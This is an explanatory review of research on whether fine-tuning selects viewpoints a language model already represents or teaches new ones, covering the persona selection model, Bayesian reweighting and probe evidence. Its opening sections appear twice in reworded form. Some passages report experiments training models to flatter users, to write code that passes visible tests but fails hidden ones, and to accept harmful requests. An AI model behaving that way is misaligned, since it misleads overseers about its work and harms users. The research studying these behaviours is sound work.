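# Does fine-tuning select viewpoints a language model already holds, or teach it new ones?

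## What the question asks and how it could be answered

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for each word that might come next. Developers train it in two stages, first on a very large collection of documents by authors with many political and social outlooks, and then on a much smaller set of chosen material that turns it into an assistant. This second stage, called fine-tuning, also changes which opinions appear in the model's answers. The model may already have been able to produce those opinions, and fine-tuning made them usual, or fine-tuning may have taught it opinions it could not produce before.

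Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is a convenient case because Meta released versions from before and after the second stage. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave both versions the unfinished sentence "Medicare for All would", which refers to a proposal for government health insurance covering everyone in the United States. The earlier version continued with "be a disaster for the American people" and then attacked the Democrats. The later version described "a proposed healthcare reform that would provide universal healthcare coverage". The earlier version did not always take the conservative side. It continued the prompt "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege".

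The model's politics changed with the prompt before the later training, and afterwards it wrote in an even-handed voice. The training may have removed the partisan voices or left them in place but unused. It may also have taught the model the even-handed voice, or the earlier version may already have been able to produce it, since encyclopaedias and wire reports are written that way.

### From next-word prediction to an assistant

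The first stage is pretraining. Software splits the documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Meta's Llama Team (2024) reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its pretraining collection contained about 15 trillion tokens, from sources running to the end of 2023. Roughly half of the collection is general knowledge, and most of the rest is mathematics and code.

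The first stage produces a base model, which continues documents but doesn't consistently answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the largest Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the second stage, answers in two sentences and stops.

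Fine-tuning is any training that changes a model's weights after pretraining, and a tuned model is one that has had such training. Post-training is the full sequence of fine-tuning stages a developer uses to turn a base model into an assistant. Four methods recur in the research on viewpoints.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with finished answers. Training raises the probability of those answers token by token, much as in pretraining.
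- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons between answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its own answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) set it out, training directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
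- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of answers to one prompt from the model itself, scores each, and reinforces those that do better than the rest of the group.

The methods differ in where their text comes from. SFT can train a model on sentences it would never have produced. GRPO can only reinforce what the model already produces at least occasionally, and it has little effect if nearly all the sampled answers agree. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of the method doesn't establish whether training teaches or selects. Demonstrations may show a model something it already does or something it cannot yet do, and reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only make familiar answers more frequent. Their argument counts against the inference that SFT teaches and reinforcement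 learning selects, and also against the common reverse view that SFT merely imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. The tuned Llama 3.1 went through several rounds of SFT and DPO, with no reinforcement learning, so any difference between the two Medicare continuations came from prepared answers and comparisons.

Some of the evidence comes from inside the network. Almost all current language models are transformers, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes as a stack of blocks through which information passes in order. Most papers call each block a layer. For every token, a layer receives a list of numbers, changes it and passes it to the next layer. The list at a given layer is called the activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.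 A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text varies, such as its author's political party. Researchers find directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. They then test whether a direction affects the model's output by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering.

### What it is to have a viewpoint

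In this report, a viewpoint is a set of correlated answers to political or social questions, such as the answers typical of one party's supporters. If someone's answer on gun control helps predict their answer on immigration, the two belong to a viewpoint, even though the prediction will often be wrong.

This definition makes viewpoints measurable. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups give different answers, and counts how often a model matches each majority. For political party, there are 200 such questions. If the model matches the first group n₁ times and the second n₂ times, its agreement score is n₁ / (n₁ + n₂). A model that matched Democrats on 120 questions and Republicans on 80 would score 0.6, and a model that matched both equally often would score 0.5. The measure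 is crude because a majority answer hides disagreement within the group, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but it is easy to reproduce. Another approach, common in psychology, treats a value as a scale between two opposites, such as collectivism and individualism, and records which end an answer is closer to.

A viewpoint is narrower than a persona, which is a simulated speaker with lasting traits, values and style. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona by what persists across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends but hold the same values in both. A senator and an anonymous commenter can share a viewpoint but almost nothing else. Evidence that fine-tuning selects a persona is therefore only indirect evidence about viewpoints.

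The word "having" is also ambiguous. A model might recognise a viewpoint in text, be able to write from it when asked, or express it when no particular viewpoint is requested. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures all three with nearly the same material. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one reflecting each end of a cultural value.

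- For recognition, the prompt describes one end and the model has to pick the action that expresses it.
- For the ability to write in a viewpoint, which they call steerability, the prompt contains the same description but instructs the model to answer the question accordingly.
- For the default, the model gets the question alone.

A model can express a narrow range of views by default and still be able to express others. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it has information that the user is vegan. A model that fails to adopt a view on request might be unable to identify which answer fits the view, or might identify it correctly and still give a different one. Distinguishing these two failures requires a separate test of whether the model can identify the answer that fits.

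Much of the apparent disagreement about fine-tuning is, I suspect many readers will find, a disagreement about which of these senses is at issue.

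## What the question asks and how it could be answered

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for each word that might come next. Developers train it in two stages, first on an enormous collection of documents by authors with a wide range of political and social outlooks, and then on a much smaller set of chosen material that turns it into an assistant. This second stage, called fine-tuning, also changes which opinions appear in the model's answers. It may make opinions the model could already produce its usual ones, or it may teach the model opinions it could not produce before.

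Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is a convenient case because Meta released versions from before and after the second stage. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave both versions the unfinished sentence "Medicare for All would", which names a proposal for government health insurance covering everyone in the United States. The earlier version continued with "be a disaster for the American people" and then attacked the Democrats. The later version described "a proposed healthcare reform that would provide universal healthcare coverage". The earlier version also completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", so its responses were not consistently conservative.

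Before fine-tuning, the model's politics changed with the prompt, and afterwards its writing was even-handed. The model may still have the partisan voices but not use them, or it may have lost them. It may already have been able to write in the even-handed voice, since encyclopaedias and wire reports use it all the time, or fine-tuning may have taught it to.

### From next-word prediction to an assistant

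The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts the documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports a pretraining collection of about 15 trillion tokens, drawn from sources up to the end of 2023. Roughly half of the tokens are general knowledge, and most of the rest are mathematics and code.

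The first stage produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer the user. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the largest Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the second stage, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

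Fine-tuning means any training that changes a model's weights after pretraining, and a tuned model is one that has had some. Post-training is the full sequence of fine-tuning stages by which a developer turns a base model into an assistant. Four methods recur in the research on viewpoints:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with finished answers. Training raises the probability of those answers token by token, much as in pretraining.
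- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons between answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its own answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. In the method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, training directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
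- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of answers to one prompt from the model itself, scores each, and reinforces those that do better than the rest of the group.

The methods differ in where the text comes from. SFT can train a model on sentences it would never have produced, while GRPO can only reinforce what the model already produces at least occasionally, and it learns little if nearly all the sampled answers agree. That might suggest that SFT teaches and reinforcement learning selects, although a common view treats SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the name of the method doesn't determine which of these happens. Demonstrations may contain what a model already does or something out of its reach, and reinforcement learning under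 a strong penalty may only make familiar answers more frequent. As Tam points out, the tuned Llama 3.1 went through several rounds of SFT and DPO with no reinforcement learning, so the difference between the two Medicare continuations came from chosen answers and comparisons.

Some of the evidence comes from inside the network. Almost all current language models are transformers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of blocks, which research on viewpoints usually calls layers. For every token, each layer receives a list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. The list at a given layer is called the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each activation holds 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of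 the text varies, such as its author's party. Researchers find directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. They can then use a method called steering to test whether a direction affects the text, by adding it to the activations, or removing it, while the model writes.

### What it is to have a viewpoint

In this report, a viewpoint is a set of correlated answers to political or social questions, such as the answers typical of one party's supporters. For example, if people's answers on gun control help to predict their answers on immigration, the two belong to the same viewpoint, even though the prediction will often be wrong.

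This definition makes viewpoints measurable. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) take American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups give different answers, and count how often a model's answer matches each majority. For political party, there are 200 such questions. If the model matches the first group n₁ times and the second n₂ times, its agreement score is n₁ / (n₁ + n₂). A model that matched Democrats on 120 questions and Republicans on 80 would score 0.6, and a score of 0.5 means the model is equally close to both. The measure is easy to reproduce but crude, since a majority answer hides disagreement within the group, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Another approach, common in psychology, treats a value as a line between two opposites, such as collectivism and individualism, and records which end an answer is closer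 to.

A viewpoint is narrower than a persona, which is a simulated speaker with lasting traits, values and style. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona by what persists across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends but hold the same values in both. A senator and an anonymous commenter can share a viewpoint and have almost nothing else in common, so evidence that fine-tuning selects a persona is only indirect evidence that it selects a viewpoint.

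The word "having" is also ambiguous. A model might recognise a viewpoint in text, be able to write from it on request, or express it by default, when the prompt calls for no particular viewpoint. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measure all three with nearly the same material. Each of their questions describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one for each end of a cultural value. To measure recognition, they describe one end and ask the model which action expresses it. To measure the ability to adopt a viewpoint, which they call steerability, they give the same description but tell the model to answer from that viewpoint. To measure the default, they give the model only the question.

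A model may be able to express viewpoints that it doesn't express by default. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Its default is narrow, but it can still recommend vegan recipes. A model that does not adopt a view on request may be unable to tell which answer fits the view, or it may identify the answer correctly and still give the other one. Only a separate test of recognition can distinguish these failures.

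The answer also depends on what it means for a base model to "already" have a viewpoint. A language model gives nearly every string of tokens a probability above zero, so on a strict reading it already contains every possible manifesto, and fine-tuning could never add one. Li and Liu propose a more useful standard, accessible support, which covers the behaviours a model can produce in practice within a limited amount of sampling and searching. By that standard, a model already has a viewpoint that appears in one continuation out of twenty, but not one that would take billions of attempts to produce. The boundary is vague and depends on how much searching someone is willing to do.

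### Four accounts of what fine-tuning does

On the selection account, fine-tuning takes a viewpoint that the base model already represents and makes it the default. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to an assistant's whole character. In the Medicare example, the pretraining data would have included plenty of neutral policy summaries, and post-training would have made their voice the model's usual one.

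According to the suppression account, fine-tuning stops some viewpoints from shaping the model's output by default but leaves them represented in the model. Tam interprets the Llama pair this way. Suppression is compatible with selection, because selection concerns where the new default came from, while suppression concerns what happened to the old voices. For example, a model could adopt a neutral voice it already had and either keep the partisan ones intact or lose them.

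On the recombination account, fine-tuning combines parts that the base model already has into a viewpoint that no single source held. An assistant might end up with an economist's opinions on trade, a campaigner's on policing and a civil servant's manner. Minder and colleagues describe the assistant persona as built from fragments of many speakers, and they attribute that picture to the persona selection model itself, so the literature distinguishes selection from recombination less sharply than the two words suggest. Selection is the simpler description if the tuned model's answers correlate with one another as some real group's answers do, while recombination fits better if each answer is familiar but the combination is not.

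According to the new-learning account, fine-tuning teaches the model a viewpoint that the base model did not represent. The clearest case would be a viewpoint from the factional politics of an invented country. A more ordinary case is a position in a dispute that began after the pretraining cutoff, though a model might still guess the sides from similar older disputes.

All four could be partly true of one model. Post-training covers many topics in several stages, and the base model will have seen a lot of text about some of those topics and very little about others. The same tuned model could answer questions about abortion in a neutral voice selected from those it learned in pretraining, retain partisan arguments on the subject but not ordinarily use them, combine positions on technology in a way that no party does, and repeat a company policy that first appeared in its fine-tuning data.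 A finding about one topic may therefore not hold for another, even in the same model.

### Tests that could tell them apart

The accounts make different predictions, at least in their pure forms. In the suppression column of this table, "the viewpoint" means the one that no longer appears in the default answers. In the other columns, it means the one that fine-tuning made the default.

| Test | Selection | Suppression | Recombination | New learning |
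|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can prompting alone draw the viewpoint from the base model? | Yes, as a whole | Yes, and from the tuned model too if the prompt is strong enough | The separate opinions, but not the combination | No |
| How few examples does fine-tuning need? | Few, enough to indicate which viewpoint | Few to silence it and few to bring it back | More, because the examples must show which parts go together | Many, and more for a richer viewpoint |
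| Do untrained questions move with trained ones? | Yes, toward the same group's answers | Yes, many topics lose their slant together | Within each part, but not across parts | Only where the training text implies an answer |
| Is the same internal direction present before and after? | Yes, with activations shifted along it | Yes, but it no longer shapes ordinary output | Directions for the parts, none for the whole | No, it appears only afterwards |
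| Does removing the viewpoint from pretraining data make it harder to instil? | Yes, much harder | No prediction, though there would be less to hide | Only if the parts go too | Hardly |

Prompting takes the least effort of these tests, but its positive results are easy to overrate. A prompt that lists ten of a party's positions supplies much of the viewpoint itself, and the model may only be extending the list. If the prompt just names the party, or opens a document that one of its supporters might have written, the model has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining. A negative result is also weak evidence that the model lacks the viewpoint. Li and Liu distinguish behaviours that appear under ordinary sampling from those that appear only among many attempts, and a researcher who samples a handful of continuations will miss the second kind.

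Counting examples rests on the idea that pointing to something known takes less information than conveying something unknown. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this precise. Just before each training example, the model gives the right answer some probability p, and −log p measures its surprise. Add up the surprise over the first pass through n examples, then subtract n times the average surprise of the finished model on fresh questions:

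excess description length = (surprise₁ + … + surpriseₙ) − n × (final average surprise)

The remainder is the usable information that training moved from the examples into the weights. If a base model already represents two parties, a few answers could be enough to show which one it should follow, so this total should stay small. Learning a party the model doesn't know should take far more information. The model's score before training doesn't show which case applies, because a dormant ability can look just like an absent one. Early examples also teach a base model the answer format, which confounds the measurement. Liu and colleagues begin every training sequence with SFT because their base models first have to learn to reply with an option number.

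Changes in a model's answers to untrained questions are probably the most telling behavioural sign, provided that those questions are different enough from the trained ones. A model trained to favour gun registration may come to favour background checks because the two are alike. If it also shifts on climate policy, similarity is a poor explanation, because views on guns don't imply views on the climate. If the training examples never connected the two, the connection must come from pretraining, where the same people tended to hold both opinions. Researchers build this distance into their designs. Liu and colleagues separate questions that are paraphrased in the training data from questions whose content never appears there, and Dierking and colleagues withhold two entire areas of life, work and family. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) hypothesizes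 that training on multiple-choice answer letters makes a model more confused about letters on unrelated questions. In that case, some of the change in its answers would have nothing to do with opinions.

The internal test depends heavily on how researchers find the direction. Supporters of different parties write about different subjects in different words, so a probe meant to detect allegiance may detect topic or style instead. A probe can also detect a property that the model never uses when writing, so researchers need to test the direction with steering as well. A direction fitted only to the tuned model may not work for the base model, whose activations may represent the same information in a different direction. The fairest comparison fits a separate probe to each model.

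Changing the pretraining data comes closest to a direct experiment, but it is by far the most expensive approach. Minder and colleagues pretrain several models on matched data, alter only the ingredient under study, and give all the models identical post-training, so any difference at the end must come from pretraining. Their larger models have 3 billion parameters and train on 500 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of Llama 3's pretraining data. Viewpoints are also hard to remove from a body of text. Removing every document that argues for a position would still leave those that describe it in order to attack it, and a model could learn from them to recognise the position and perhaps to argue for it.

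## The theory that fine-tuning reweights existing viewpoints

In its mathematical form, the selection account treats a base model as a weighted mixture of simulated speakers, and each fine-tuning example as evidence about which of them is speaking. A viewpoint becomes the default because the speakers who hold it gain weight, while each speaker's opinions stay the same. The idea began as a claim about prompts, and researchers later applied it to fine-tuning.

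### From inferring an author to choosing an assistant

Documents in a pretraining collection contradict one another, but a single document is usually fairly consistent, because one person wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can't predict the rest of a document well without internally representing who probably wrote the beginning. Suppose a text claims that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but a plausible continuation depends on what else such an author would believe.

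Andreas tested the argument on an artificial encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten propositions by one author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network, of an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles and then had it write new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. A probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network wrote A propositions 89% of the time.

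The network as a whole had no consistent opinion about the propositions, but it could produce text from either consistent viewpoint, and changing its internal state was enough to select one. Real authors are much harder to sort into types, and unlike this encyclopaedia's authors, they write to achieve something.

Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to Andreas and to janus, a pseudonymous writer who described language models as simulators in 2022. In that description, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like objects that move according to those laws. A view such as opposition to abortion belongs to a character, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself holds it. Janus also rejected the idea that a prompt picks from a fixed set of characters, since a prompt can describe people and situations that appear in no training document.

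In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a related claim about fine-tuning itself. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

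Only 13 of the 1,000 examples contained toxic or malicious requests, which the answers partly or fully refused. The tuned model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though it did worse when the malicious intent was implicit. This looks like selection, because a few examples brought out a cautious manner that extended to new requests. The 13 examples may not be the only cause, since many of the others also show a helpful and measured writer.

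However, the hypothesis is about format, and a viewpoint is more than that. An even-handed tone might count as format, but a position on gun control does not. The evidence is mixed even for the abilities the hypothesis was meant to cover. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates a shallow part of what alignment adds to a model and gives the base model only that part. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the resulting model still fell short of the fully tuned model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

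Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters rely on unrelated arguments. Some emphasise how few examples a model needs, others how few parameters training has to change, and others how much people can achieve without changing any. Critics have taken the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after very little training. The paper bases its own definition on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. This approach broadly resembles Donoway and colleagues' count of the information that training moves into the weights.

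### The mixture formula

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to an assistant's character. In pretraining, a model learns a distribution over personas, which includes various possibilities for the "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples then count as evidence about this character. If x is a prompt and y an answer, the model's probability for the answer is

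P(y | x) = Σ w_k P_k(y | x)

Here P_k(y | x) is the probability that persona k would give the answer, and w_k is the weight of that persona. The weights add up to one. After a training example in which the answer to x is y, Bayes' rule gives

new w_k = w_k P_k(y | x) / P(y | x)

A persona gains weight if it gave the answer a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The personas themselves do not change.

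The weight of a viewpoint is the total weight of the personas that hold it, so the style of the training examples also affects which viewpoints gain weight. Fine-tuning on a thousand conservative answers written like legal briefs will increase the weight of conservative personas, but it will also increase the weight of lawyer personas, and may therefore strengthen other views that lawyers tend to share.

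Similarly, the weights hardly move when the prompt instructs the speaker to argue for a position, because almost every persona would comply and the probabilities P_k(y | x) are therefore close to one another. Marks and colleagues compare training on such a prompt to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, make the weights depend explicitly on the prompt. They write the weight of a persona φ as p(φ | x), the probability of that persona given the prompt x. A prompt that reads like a party's press release therefore shifts the weights before any fine-tuning. Choi and Li used this to decide which examples to put in a prompt when they wanted a model to adopt a given persona. By Bayes' rule, the best examples are those with the highest ratio

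p(x | φ) / p(x)

that is, statements the persona would be likely to make but the model would otherwise be unlikely to produce. To estimate the numerator, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the persona's statements. They used this copy only to score candidate examples. The original model, with its weights unchanged, answered the test questions after seeing the three examples with the highest scores.

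The test covered 99 personas. For each one, the model had to answer yes to statements that fit the persona and no to the rest. A chat version of Llama 2 gave the right answer 65.5% of the time without examples and 88.1% with the three selected ones. Three random examples raised the score to 79.7%, so the selection rule accounts for just over a third of the improvement. Telling the model to assume the persona by name gave only 53.9%, close to guessing.

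These results support the formula as a guide to prompting. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning because fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the network's weights and so may alter the personas.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a base model contains three viewpoints, A, B and C, with weights 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A developer fine-tunes it on answers that agree with a certain kind of statement. The probability that someone would agree with such a statement is 0.2 for viewpoint A, 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C. The probability that they would answer yes to a question on an unrelated subject, which is not in the fine-tuning data, is 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C.

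At the start, the model says yes to the untrained question with probability

0.60 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.584

Five "agree" examples multiply each viewpoint's starting weight by the fifth power of its probability of agreeing. This gives about 0.0002 for A, 0.1278 for B and 0.0059 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives the new weights, 0.001, 0.954 and 0.044. The table shows how the model changes along the way, with each example counted as independent evidence.

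| "Agree" examples | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Agrees with trained statement | Says yes to untrained question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 44% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.707 | 0.020 | 64% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 75% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.954 | 0.044 | 80% | 12% |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 85% | 31% |

The probability of answering yes to the untrained question falls from 58% to 12%, although no example mentioned its subject. This happens because people who agree with the trained statements tend to answer no to the untrained question. The selection account predicts this kind of spillover. It takes only a few examples because A and B differ so strongly on the trained statements that each example makes B four times as likely relative to A.

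C fits the training data slightly better than B, and this advantage accumulates with more examples until C overtakes B at the thirty-second. The probability of "yes" on the untrained question then rises toward 50%, which is C's answer. So even in this simple theory, more of the same data can reverse a side effect, and an experiment that measures spillover at only one point in training may do so while the probability is still falling or after it has started to rise.

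### What reweighting cannot do

Fine-tuning cannot select a viewpoint with a weight of zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights and zero stays zero, but it can select one with a very small weight. A viewpoint that starts at one in a million can match the combined weight of all the others after ten examples if each example is four times as likely under that viewpoint as under the others, because four to the tenth power is slightly more than a million. If each example is only a little more likely under that viewpoint, it needs far more of them.

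Reweighting also can't push the probability of an answer outside the range that the personas span. In the worked example, training could never make the model agree with the trained statement more than 90% of the time, because no persona agrees more often than C, which agrees 90% of the time. The probability of a "yes" to the untrained statement has to stay between 10% and 90%.

In practice, fine-tuning often makes a behavior nearly certain. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small tuned model, to accept harmful requests. Before this training, it accepted none of them by default and 76.1% when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) told it to accept them. Afterwards, it accepted 100% without any such prompt. Reweighting could explain this result if the model already had a persona that always accepts and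 the system prompt failed to give it all the weight. The result would also be expected if training had changed the persona.

Reweighting is more restricted for combinations of answers. Suppose the developer in the worked example wants a model that agrees with the trained statement and also says yes to the untrained question. Reweighting can raise the probability of either answer alone to 90%. But if a single persona gives both answers, and answers the two questions independently, the probability of the combination is 18% under A, 8% under B and 45% under C, so no set of weights can raise it above 45%. A model that reliably gave both answers would have to combine A's answer to one question with B's or C's answer to the other, as the recombination account describes.

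All of these limits depend on what counts as a persona. If every possible document had its own persona, any change in a model's output would count as reweighting personas, and the theory would rule out nothing. It can rule something out only if the personas are few enough, or broad enough, that a persona's answer to one question constrains its answers to others. The simulator view's objection to a fixed set of personas matters here, because if a base model can already assemble new speakers from a description, some apparent recombinations may be selections from a much larger set.

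### What the persona selection model does not claim

The model proposed by Marks and colleagues is looser than the formula, and they list several claims that it does not make.

- They do not claim that the Assistant persona explains everything an AI assistant does.
- They do not rule out new capabilities. No persona from pretraining knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it. In their interpretation, the model learns that the Assistant knows this syntax.
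- They do not claim that there is a single, consistent Assistant. Post-training leaves a distribution of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows it further. A prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant complies.
- They do not claim that a model always stays in character. When a user asks an assistant to repeat one word over and over, for example, its output can turn into text that resembles pretraining data.
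- They do not claim that the simulation is accurate. A model that gives 9.11 as larger than 9.9 may be portraying a competent Assistant badly.

If post-training can teach a model that the Assistant knows a new syntax, it can presumably also teach it that the Assistant holds a new opinion. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining the Assistant as well as eliciting it, and refinement could include adding opinions. Their theory therefore favours selection as the usual process but does not exclude the possibility that fine-tuning teaches new viewpoints. They leave the question of which kinds of post-training learning the theory would rule out to future work.

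### Why gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule

Marks and colleagues call the strict version of the theory the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, and they consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. One difficulty is that developers fine-tune with gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule. Gradient descent adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction makes the training answer more probable. The persona weights w_k do not exist as separate numbers in the network, so nothing confines the adjustment to them.

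Even if they did exist and training could change nothing else, gradient descent would behave differently. Suppose that each weight in the worked example comes from an adjustable score a_k, through the usual formula

w_k = exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j)

For one training example, the gradient for a_k is r_k − w_k, where r_k is the weight that Bayes' rule would give persona k after that example. The first "agree" example gives gradients of −0.33 for A, +0.32 for B and +0.01 for C. C predicted the answer better than B did, so Bayes' rule raises the ratio of C's weight to B's by an eighth, but a gradient step of size one lowers it by about a quarter. This happens because a persona that starts with little weight gets only a small gradient. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning favors a common viewpoint that roughly fits the examples over a rare one that fits them better, at least at first.

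Developers also show a model the same examples several times. Zhou and colleagues made fifteen passes through their 1,000 examples and chose a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth. Someone reasoning by Bayes' rule would count each example once, because rereading it provides no new evidence. Counting each of the five invented examples ten times, as if there were fifty, would give C about 90% of the weight and bring the untrained "yes" back up to 46%. In the online discussion of the persona selection model, one commenter suggested that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian reasoning, but with settings that usually give each new document more influence than a pretraining document had. On that view, the theory would correctly predict the direction of the change but not its size.

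The effects of fine-tuning also depend on which layers it changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares models in which fine-tuning could alter only three consecutive layers or blocks. The researchers trained the models toward an "unsafe" persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared there and in other domains. In all ten pairs of domains they examined, for the same increase in the training domain, the persona spread more to the other domain when the changes were in early layers than when they were in deep ones. Bayes' rule has no term for layers. With the same starting model and examples, it would give the same result wherever the changes were made, so the mixture formula alone cannot predict how far a trained persona will spread.

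Gradient descent can also alter what a persona would say. *R²A* (2026) separates two steps in a model's behaviour, both of which could go wrong when someone asks for a persona. The first is persona selection, which determines the persona that applies to the task, and the second is persona realization, which determines how that persona acts. In simplified notation, with z for the persona,

P(y | x) = ∫ q(z | x) P(y | x, z) dz

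where q is selection and the second factor is realization. Fine-tuning could change either factor, by switching to a speaker who already held the trained opinion or by giving the same speaker a new one. Answers to untrained questions help to tell these apart, since only a switch should bring another speaker's opinions with it. Even then the separation is not clean, because the formula describes behaviour and does not require the network to carry out the two steps in separate parts.

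### How far a change of persona reaches

The simple formula has one set of weights, but a model may act as different personas in different settings, so opinions trained under one system prompt may not appear under another. Zhao and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model has a default persona that influences its behaviour everywhere, and local personas tied to particular prompts. Training should therefore carry over to other prompts if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes only a local one.

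To test this, they trained two small models on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models in all. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position. Prompts that moved the activations further tended to produce narrower behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

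Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance directly. They trained a model to respond under a "playful" system prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it on the new behaviours under the playful prompt. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points, and that of the coding shortcut from 18.5 to about zero. The narrowness of goblin mentions fell less, from 61.9 to 51.3. Matching the playful prompt to an "amnesiac" persona instead also reduced all three, though less. That training also brought the prompt closer to the default, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of distance from that of extra training.

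None of the four behaviours is a political opinion. But if opinions behave the same way, two developers could train the same views into the same model and get different results. One model might express the views under any prompt, and the other only under a particular one. Fine-tuning would appear to have failed to select the views if someone tested the second model without that prompt.

### Whether the persona explains the whole assistant

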